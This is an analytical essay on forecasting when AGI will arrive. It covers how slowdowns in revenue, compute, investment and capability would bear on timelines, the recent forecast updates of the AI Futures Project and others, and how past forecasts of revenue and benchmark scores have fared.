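Revenue, investment, compute and capability tend to rise together, but not always. In November 2026, AI share prices fell sharply and investors became less willing to pay for data centres. At about the same time, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

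The table sets each kind of slowdown against both versions of the AGI hypothesis.

| What slows | AGI by a stated date | AGI at some time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | No contradiction, and usually weak evidence against it | No contradiction | Price cuts or slow adoption can hold back sales while models improve |
| Investment | No contradiction, but a long fall makes later dates less likely | No contradiction | Labs keep the chips they already have, and the same money buys more compute each year |
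| Compute | No contradiction, but AGI becomes less likely by any date well after the slowdown begins | No contradiction | Progress toward AGI takes longer |
| Capability | Contradiction if the remaining progress is too slow to reach AGI in time | No contradiction unless progress stops for good | AGI is itself a level of capability |

Even a slowdown in capabilities would rule out only the earlier forecasts of AGI. Suppose AGI requires another 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate AGI is three years away, and if the rate falls to nine points a year, it is five years away. The slowdown would make a forecast of AGI within four years false, but not a forecast of AGI within six.

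### The argument that AGI comes by 2030 or progress slows

The October 2026 edition of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. AGI here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, which is a stricter standard than matching them.

The two main inputs to AI progress are compute and researchers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute available for training and running AI triples each year and expects rapid growth to last until at least 2028. After that, both inputs are likely to run into limits.

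AI chips already take up around half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity, so they can't gain much more by displacing phone chips. If AI chip output doubled every year and total capacity grew by 20% a year, AI chips would need all of it within about 16 months. From 2029, the supply of chipmaking machines might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year. Chips also become about 30% more efficient each year, so compute would grow by roughly 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

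The research workforce can't keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000. 80,000 Hours thinks steady progress requires an exponentially growing number of researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If growth in both compute and staff slowed dramatically, two years of progress might take five to seven years.

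If AI improved fast enough, it could remove these limits itself, either by earning enough to pay for new factories and power stations or by doing research that would otherwise need more people. 80,000 Hours expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032. If AI still can't contribute to AI research by then, the chance of AGI in any later year will be substantially lower.

The article's probabilities are less stark than its main claim. Assuming no major pause, it gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects in the next few years, a 30% chance that this will happen later but before 2036, and a 30% chance to everything else, including decades without such effects. It adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

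If the 40% covers the time until the end of 2029, the yearly chance falls from about 12% before 2030 to 5% between 2030 and 2035. If transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2030, the forecast still implies even odds that it will arrive in the next six years. The two outcomes in the main claim are also compatible, since AGI might arrive in 2029 and compute growth might still slow in 2030.

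### How a slowdown changes the yearly chance

The chance of AGI falls when compute growth slows, as a simple example shows. Suppose AGI needs between one and a million times today's training compute, and the requirement is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range. Suppose also that compute grows fourfold a year for three years and then 1.4-fold a year, roughly the rate at which chips become cheaper.

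Fourfold growth covers log₁₀(4) = 0.60 factors of ten a year. The chance of reaching AGI is therefore 0.60 / 6, or 10%, in each of the first three years, which puts about 30% of the probability before the slowdown. Growth of 1.4-fold covers 0.15 factors of ten a year, so the yearly chance drops to about 2.5%.

The median is the time when compute has covered half the range, or three factors of ten. At a constant fourfold rate, that takes five years. With the slowdown, compute covers 1.8 factors of ten in the first three years and takes another eight years to cover the remaining 1.2, so the median is about eleven years away.

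| Time from now | Chance of AGI if compute keeps growing fourfold | Chance of AGI with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 30% |
| 5 years | 50% | 35% |
| 10 years | 100% | 47% |
| 20 years | 100% | 72% |
| 32 years | 100% | 100% |

The slowdown doesn't affect the chance of AGI within three years, and the chance that AGI eventually arrives stays at 100%. The slowdown most affects the chance of AGI within about ten years.

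The yearly chances of 10% and 2.5% are shares of the original probability. If three years pass without AGI, 70% of that probability remains, and dividing by it gives a chance of AGI in the fourth year of about 3.5% with the slowdown and 14% without it.

The example leaves out better algorithms, AI's own contribution to research, and anything besides compute that AGI might need. It also assumes that a million times today's compute is enough, which makes AGI certain eventually. If there were a 20% chance that no amount of compute would be enough, every figure in the table would fall by a fifth, and the median with the slowdown would move from eleven years to about sixteen.

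Spreading the probability evenly is also an assumption, and someone who thinks AGI is close would assign more probability to the first two factors of ten.

### AGI first, a compute slowdown afterwards

If AGI arrives in the next two or three years, a later shortage of chips can't delay it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

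Others who take short timelines seriously were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still thought extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The new forecasts also relied heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, and outsiders can't examine the study's most important evidence.

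AGI could also arrive without preventing the slowdown. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, describes such a future in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (August 2026). In that post, "takeoff" means the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon leaves humanity far behind.

Nesov's main idea is that current methods produce AI that reasons fast but learns slowly. A language model can generate reasoning at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but adding a deep new skill requires training the next model, which takes weeks or months.

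Nesov expects models to be able to run this process themselves sometime between 2028 and 2032. A model would find gaps in its own abilities, write practice tasks with automatic grading, and train a successor that could do those tasks. Nesov counts this as AGI because such a system could learn any subject, given enough rounds of training. Taking people out of the process wouldn't speed it up much, because most of the time is spent waiting for chips to finish the training.

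With 1,000 times as much compute, each round could take a thousandth of the time. Human industry can't provide that much compute soon. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2031 will need 10 gigawatts of chips for training, so a thousandfold increase would take 10,000 gigawatts, about eight times the present generating capacity of the United States. He expects compute growth to be somewhat slower in 2028 to 2032 than it is now, and then to slow sharply as the number of old chips being retired starts to catch up with the number of new ones.

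In this scenario, growth resumes through robots. AGI makes robots useful for most work, which creates enormous demand for them, and manufacturers convert their factories to meet it, as chipmakers did after ChatGPT. Nesov supposes that once robots can build more robots without much human labour, their industry could double in size every year, growing about 1,000-fold in ten years.

| Stage in Nesov's scenario | Dates |
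|---|---|
| AI builds its own successors and becomes a slow-learning AGI | 2028–2032 |
| AGI makes robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Compute growth slows sharply | From 2032 |
| Robot-run industry can build as much compute as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Robot-run industry can build 1,000 times as much | 2044–2050 |

By the last stage, AI would make discoveries in months that would otherwise take it centuries. Nesov therefore thinks that by 2050 at the latest, and probably by 2040 to 2045, AI will have found a faster way of learning, a discovery that would start the takeoff.

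He offers these dates as an upper limit, and his own forecast is earlier. He gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, because someone could discover a faster way of learning at any time and there would already be enough compute to exploit it. He doesn't expect takeoff after 2060 unless a ban, pause or other disruption delays it. If the other 50% falls between 2033 and 2050, the yearly chance averages just under 3%, compared with almost 8% before 2033.

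Several commenters thought the scenario was too slow. One said that models had been improving so quickly that superintelligence seemed likely by 2030. Another doubted that a single weakness, the inability to learn continuously, could hold AI back for a decade when people and AI were both working on it. Nesov replied that a breakthrough would bring takeoff forward without affecting his upper limit. He also pointed out that continuous learning is an old, unsolved problem.

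Nesov compared the possible delay to the 60 years it took to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A commenter answered that the transformer would have been useless on earlier computers, so its late arrival doesn't show that inventing it was hard. This objection weakens the case for a long wait, but it also supports Nesov's view that new methods often have to wait for more compute.

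The same commenter found a compute slowdown implausible, arguing that Nvidia has planned faster chips through 2028, TSMC can build more factories, and Google and Chinese companies could make up for delays elsewhere. Nesov answered that transistors are barely shrinking and newer chips need more time on ASML's chip-printing machines. This answer seems strong for chips in general, since Google's chips need the same machines, but it depends on how quickly ASML can expand.

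Nesov's critics also expected robots to arrive sooner, because investors could pay for robot factories before robots were profitable, as they had for data centres. One cited optimistic projections that robotics would grow from $50 billion to $2.5 trillion by 2035. Nesov said these projections weren't far from his own dates, since the car industry, his benchmark for robot production, takes in $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year.

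The upper limit depends most on how fast the robot industry doubles. If each doubling took two years instead of one, the thousandfold increase would come between 2054 and 2059, just before Nesov's limit of 2060. At three years, it would come between 2064 and 2069. No industry of that size has doubled every year for a decade, so the claim about 2060 looks less certain than he suggests.

In this scenario, AGI exists for much of the 2030s, but chip factories limit how much work it can do. If there are enough chips in 2032 for AGI to do the work of 10 million people, and compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, AGI could do the work of about 54 million people by 2037, still a small part of the world's workforce. Revenue could grow faster than compute, because customers might pay far more for each chip, but its growth could still look modest for a technology that can do almost any mental work.

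### Better algorithms while compute slows

Algorithms could keep improving after compute growth slows. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), divides growth in effective compute into three parts. Each year, the compute that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11.

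If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at their current rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Gains that now take a year would take about 1.6 years.

That calculation is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. One commenter on Nesov's post claimed that over 90% of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, though another thought the data supported this less well than it seemed. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, algorithms would improve only 1.4-fold a year and effective compute would grow about 2.1-fold. Gains that took a year before the slowdown would then take more than three.

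The same uncertainty affects the example of yearly chances. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute growth, the growth of effective compute would fall from 12-fold to 4.2-fold a year. A yearly chance of AGI that started at 10% would then fall to about 5.8%, and the median would be six and a half years away instead of eleven.

METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which gives some support to the optimistic case. But training compute was still growing, so the study can't show whether algorithms would improve as quickly if compute growth slowed.

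Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the opposing arguments. The writer Ramez Naam expects each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the one before. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These arguments make it less likely that better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips for a decade, but they are consistent with a year or two of fast progress after compute growth slows.

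### Falling prices and flat revenue

Revenue can stop growing because AI gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year, even if hardware spending doesn't grow. At a fourfold annual fall, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Prices have fallen even faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that puts the average at 13-fold. They expect the work today's models can do to become a commodity, which buyers can get from many interchangeable suppliers.

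If the price of AI work falls fivefold in a year and customers buy five times as much, revenue stays flat even though AI does five times as much work. The newest models may also be far better than last year's. Flat revenue would then be evidence of competition between suppliers, and forecasters could infer almost nothing from it about when AGI will arrive.

Some customers will keep paying more for the best models. A bank defending itself against AI hackers, for example, can't safely use a model that is a year behind the hackers' model. Advanced models may also need much more compute for each task. Both effects would support revenue at the most capable labs.

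A long revenue slowdown matters more than a short one, mainly because it can lead to a compute slowdown. If revenue stayed flat for years, few investors would keep paying for ever larger data centres.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments may also slow AI because they think AGI is close. Chan and Huamani report that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 to let safety measures catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

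The call had little visible effect at first. METR found in October that Anthropic's progress was still speeding up. In November the company announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which barely changes a forecast for 2030.

Some proposals are much more ambitious. In July, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict that it will happen. It followed with tentative proposals for US regulation in August and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* in November.

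An agreement to slow down needs a measure of progress that companies can check. thezvi reports that OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity over time and proposed using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A limit on compute alone would not limit progress from better algorithms.

A deliberate slowdown can make a forecast of AGI's arrival date wrong without showing that AGI is harder to build. Suppose AGI by 2030 is 60% likely without an agreement to slow development and 10% likely with one, and an agreement has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 45%. If governments sign the agreement, the probability falls to 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

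This is why Lifland and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both assume in their forecasts that no major slowdown of this kind will happen. If one does, it would be unfair to count a missed date as a technical error, but a reader who wants to know when AGI will arrive still needs to know how likely an agreement is. A permanent worldwide ban could even make the undated hypothesis false, because the hypothesis is that people will build AGI, not only that they could.

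A deliberate slowdown can also make revenue a misleading measure of progress toward AGI. If a lab moved half its research chips to serving customers, it would develop new models more slowly, but its sales would probably rise.

### Which slowdown would count against AGI

The strongest evidence against AGI by a given date would be slower progress in capability while compute and research staff kept growing. That could mean current methods are reaching their limits, whereas more chips might fix a slowdown caused by a chip shortage.

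80,000 Hours describes how this could happen. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers, but stay poor at long, vaguely defined projects whose results computers can't check. Most office jobs include a lot of such work. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the engineer gets only 1.8 times as much done overall.

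Once AI had automated all the easily checked tasks, its revenue would stop growing, free models would catch up, and investors would have less reason to fund more research. Revenue would be flat in this case because AI's capabilities had hit a limit, which would be much worse news for AGI than flat revenue caused by a price war. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would have to check whether new models were getting better at long, messy tasks.

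This example uses invented numbers to illustrate roughly how much the evidence matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2031 and then sees one of these slowdowns last for a year.

| Slowdown observed | Its chance if AGI arrives by 2031 | Its chance if AGI doesn't | New probability of AGI by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Compute | 15% | 30% | 25% |
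| Capability, while compute keeps growing | 10% | 40% | 14% |

The table leaves out investment, because a slowdown there would mostly matter through its later effect on compute.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a real example of such a revision. The author had thought exceptionally fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and when it didn't happen, lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Steady progress had also made the time-horizon trend look more reliable, which was a reasonable argument for raising the probability of full automation by 2033, but the author thought the evidence for lowering that probability was stronger.

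A single disappointing year should barely change confidence that AGI will eventually arrive. In 2024, many people thought progress from larger models was stalling, but training models to reason then brought large gains. 80,000 Hours says that a new source of progress has appeared every one or two years. A ten-year stall despite several large increases in compute and several new training methods would be much stronger evidence that AGI requires something people may never find.

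## How forecasters combine trends and thresholds, and how they have done

Revenue, benchmark scores and surveys of staff all give some evidence about when AGI will arrive, and a forecaster who wants one date has to decide how much weight to give each. The AI Futures Project explains its choices in unusual detail, and some of its earlier forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Three methods in one forecast

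*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by extending trends in METR's time horizon, coding uplift or the leading developer's revenue. The time-horizon method works like the revenue method, but the forecaster guesses the horizon that would go with an AC instead of the revenue. The rest of the model, which is the same for all three methods, estimates when a developer will have enough effective compute for an AC, allowing for slower growth in chips and for AI's own help with research.

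Each forecaster then gives every method a weight, and the model averages the resulting probabilities:

P(AC by date t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t),

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose uplift has a weight of 60% and the other two have 20% each. If the methods give an AC by the end of 2028 chances of 70%, 50% and 40%, the combined chance is 60%. It would also be 60% if all three methods gave exactly that figure, so agreement between the methods doesn't make the average any more confident.

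All three forecasters prefer uplift, mainly because they have a clearer idea of how much an AC would speed up coding than of the revenue or time horizon that would accompany it. They aren't sure that any finite time horizon would be enough. They also disagree about how sharply the time-horizon trend will curve upward, which can change the forecast date a lot. However, outsiders can measure time horizon, and it is more closely related to coding than revenue is.

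### Whether the agreement is independent

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave almost the same date "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, so he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. A fourth estimate gave a similar result. If events kept moving at about 75% of the speed of the project's *AI 2027* scenario, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

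The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs. Someone who already feels that an AC is about two years away will tend to find inputs plausible when they fit that feeling, even without calculating the result. The inputs are uncertain enough to allow this. If time horizons double every four months, requiring a horizon of one working year instead of one working month delays the AC by 14 months, and nobody knows which requirement is right. The methods also share the rest of the model, so an error in its compute forecast would shift all three dates together.

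Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views. They tried to choose the numbers before seeing the results, although Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

A better check is to compare the dates that different people get from the same methods. These are the three authors' overall forecasts for an AC in August 2026, after each adjusted the model's output by judgement.

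| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are more than two years apart, and the dates for a 90% chance are forty years apart. One person's forecasts from three methods agreed more closely than three people's forecasts did, which suggests that a forecast depends more on who makes it than on the method.

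Some of the difference comes from how far each author trusts the model. Halstead's version gave an AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he cut these to 60% and 80% because they felt too confident. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with an older model, which put a similar milestone in December 2028 when his own median was 2030. By August, he thought his own date looked closer to the truth.

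### From April to November 2026

The project's dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The change came largely from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

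In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Its reasons included a new version of METR's time-horizon tests and results for newly tested models. In August, it moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that it was forecasting what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. Until then, its forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for government intervention.

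The November 10 update was much larger and concerned a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Lifland and colleagues now all expected it in 2027, and gave AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They want companies to slow development in this way, starting with an industry-wide pause.

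METR's study of Anthropic was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that Anthropic was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
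| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different assumptions and discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate. Requiring the runs to also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because it rules out many of the runs in which the speedup was growing fastest.

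These methods have the same weakness as the three in August, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the August model put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Someone who trusted that model should have been somewhat skeptical of the new estimate. Suppose METR's study had a 70% chance of giving such a result if the speedup was that large, and a 15% chance if it was smaller. By Bayes' rule, the result should have raised that person's probability of the large speedup from 4% to only about 16%.

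Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong. That conclusion is defensible, since the model's low estimate of AI's help was always partly a guess and was one of the assumptions they had made more cautious in 2025. But they couldn't establish what had gone wrong, and they said they had published quickly and might have made errors.

### Reasons to change less

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agreed with the direction of the update but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. He said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

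One of his reasons is that METR's report contained less news than people's reactions suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, so anyone whose forecast jumped in November was mostly correcting an earlier mistake. He also asked whether forecasts should depend so heavily on exactly where a few points fall on one graph. Past measurements are noisy, and when growth is accelerating, a small error in the acceleration can greatly change the forecast date of a milestone. He therefore advised people to have plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

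Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more technical case. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research. The forecast for AI that beats experts at everything also depends on AI going from automating research to automating other work, which people who expect AGI late usually doubt. They think AI will need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly, and METR's study offers no evidence against this view.

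Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's researchers probably had more chips for experiments than they would have had under the old trend, since it makes sense to give productive researchers more compute. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

His third argument concerns the speedup that staff report. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the models make each researcher about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall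 pace by only 10% to 12%.

Multiplying that by the effect of extra experiment compute gives a pace about 1.4 times the old one. This is within the range METR thought possible, though well below its central estimate of two. The OpenAI answers probably understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be somewhat larger than the answers imply.

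He also points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models had caught up with its rivals' public models. If automated research already determined which lab leads, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind, because its internal models seemed weaker.

### Expert panels and forecasting sites

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates and use different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus.

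| Forecast | What the AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace even the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, July 2026 | Pass a fairly easy test of human-like conversation and a few set tests, including school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
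| Metaculus, first general AI system, July 2026 | Pass a much harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Superforecasters on the institute's panel gave 2047 as the date for AGI. These dates assume that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that condition. The panel's median probability that the condition would be met was 80%, which puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

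Definitions explain part of the spread. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates plausibly reflects the harder tests, especially the one that needs a robot. But definitions can't explain why the institute's experts give a much later date than the AI Futures Project. The project's definition should give the later date, because beating the top experts is harder than beating a professional at the 90th percentile, yet its date is about twenty years earlier.

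Some of that gap may come from timing, since the institute ran its survey about six months before METR published its study. The project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about how quickly AI will learn the messy work that fills most jobs.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* combines a detailed story with numerical forecasts. The two need different tests, and the numbers are easier to grade. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the scenario's account of the goals its AI systems would develop, because any specific guess of that kind is unlikely to be right.

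In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to a range of 70% to 90% in August.

Grouping the predictions by category gave an average of 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%. The time-horizon grade was 66% against the project's original graph, which contained an error, and 104% against a corrected version. Progress was slower than the original graph but matched the corrected one.

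The individual results differed even more. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's revenue run rate would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached only 74.5%.

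Uplift, the speedup from AI, was furthest behind. The project estimated that it had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while revenue had reached 80%. Revenue's grade depends on the scoring method, since OpenAI's run rate was slightly ahead of the prediction. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. A reply defending the scenario pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

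By November, the AI Futures Project thought the effect of AI on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the turnaround from 17% in February is surely real, because the models improved a lot in 2026. But the February grade was low mainly because the project had revised its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and the November grade came from a new study. Nobody can check either estimate the way an auditor can check revenue.

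### Forecasts of revenue and spending

Most forecasters expected too little revenue in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects several forecasts, including Todd's own, which he says may turn out too high. The table adds a single forecaster's prediction from January 2026.

| Forecast | Predicted run rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38B | About $65B to $71B |
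| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90B | About $131B by the end of October |
| One forecaster, January 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110B | About $131B by the end of October, without xAI |
| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225B | About $131B by the end of October, for OpenAI and Anthropic |

These errors are small when measured in time, because revenue was growing so fast. Anthropic passed $38 billion in April or May, four or five months before any company reaches that level in the scenario. The superforecasters' prediction was also about five months late, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $90 billion by July.

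The companies' own plans did no better overall. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic expected fourfold growth or less. Fourfold growth would have given Anthropic about $18 billion for the year, but it booked $33.2 billion in nine months. OpenAI's plan was more accurate. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Timothy B. Lee gave an 80% chance that both companies would meet their goals. OpenAI's goal was $30 billion, which it should pass comfortably, since it booked $10 billion in the third quarter and has had a run rate of about $50 billion since then.

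Extending the old trend would therefore have worked better than using company plans for Anthropic, and somewhat worse for OpenAI, whose November run rate was 18% below its trend. A forecaster in January had no obvious way to know for which company the trend would work better.

Forecasters underestimated spending too. The same article expected large technology companies' capital spending to pass $500 billion in 2026 but to grow by less than in 2025. Spending did pass $500 billion, but on Wachter and Wachter's figures its growth rose from 69% to about 100%.

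Revenue forecasts for 2025 had mixed success. Participants in the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 by a factor of about two. The 13 people answering Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) forecast $29.9 billion, close to the actual $30.5 billion. But they could revise their answers as new figures came out, because the question was open until the end of 2025, so their success is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made years ahead would be.

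### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of benchmark scores have missed in both directions, and some were years out.

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Probably September 2026, though the proof still needs full checking |
| Experts: 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | End of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
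| Todd: 97% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Survey participants: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 81% at the end of 2025 |

The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a weak reason to think the panel's date for AGI is also too late, because AI can do very well on programming puzzles and still be unable to run a clinic.

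Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged small gains at low scores. On a hard test, the step from 2% to 4% is about as large as the step from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems stuck near zero may be about to improve quickly.

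In contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some influential forecasts predicted much faster progress than AI has made on real work. He cites data from OpenAI's own research, where the length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while most work is messier.

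Todd and Naam can both be right, because Todd mostly counts benchmarks and Naam counts tasks inside a company. Naam's evidence is closer to what matters for revenue and AGI, but it covers only a few months and depends on which tasks staff chose to give the AI.

It is unclear whether revenue and spending are easier to forecast than capability. In 2026, the revenue forecasts were off by months and some of the capability forecasts by years, but the capability forecasts with the largest errors also looked furthest ahead. The 2025 survey gave the opposite result. Its participants were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

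The record also covers only two years and a few companies, and the forecasts in it aren't independent. Six people underestimated revenue during the same boom, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to six separate ones.

An April 2026 review of AGI forecasting rates compute and investment as the more reliable signals, but calls compute necessary but not sufficient. The results of *AI 2027* are consistent with this. Its compute forecasts were mostly on schedule in 2025, while the research speedup that was supposed to follow was far behind.

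### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. This is the same idea as Amodei's "country of geniuses".

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but finds it too vague to check. Greenblatt therefore tried to define powerful AI more precisely and worked out what would have to happen along the way if the forecast were true, so that outsiders could tell before the deadline if it was failing.

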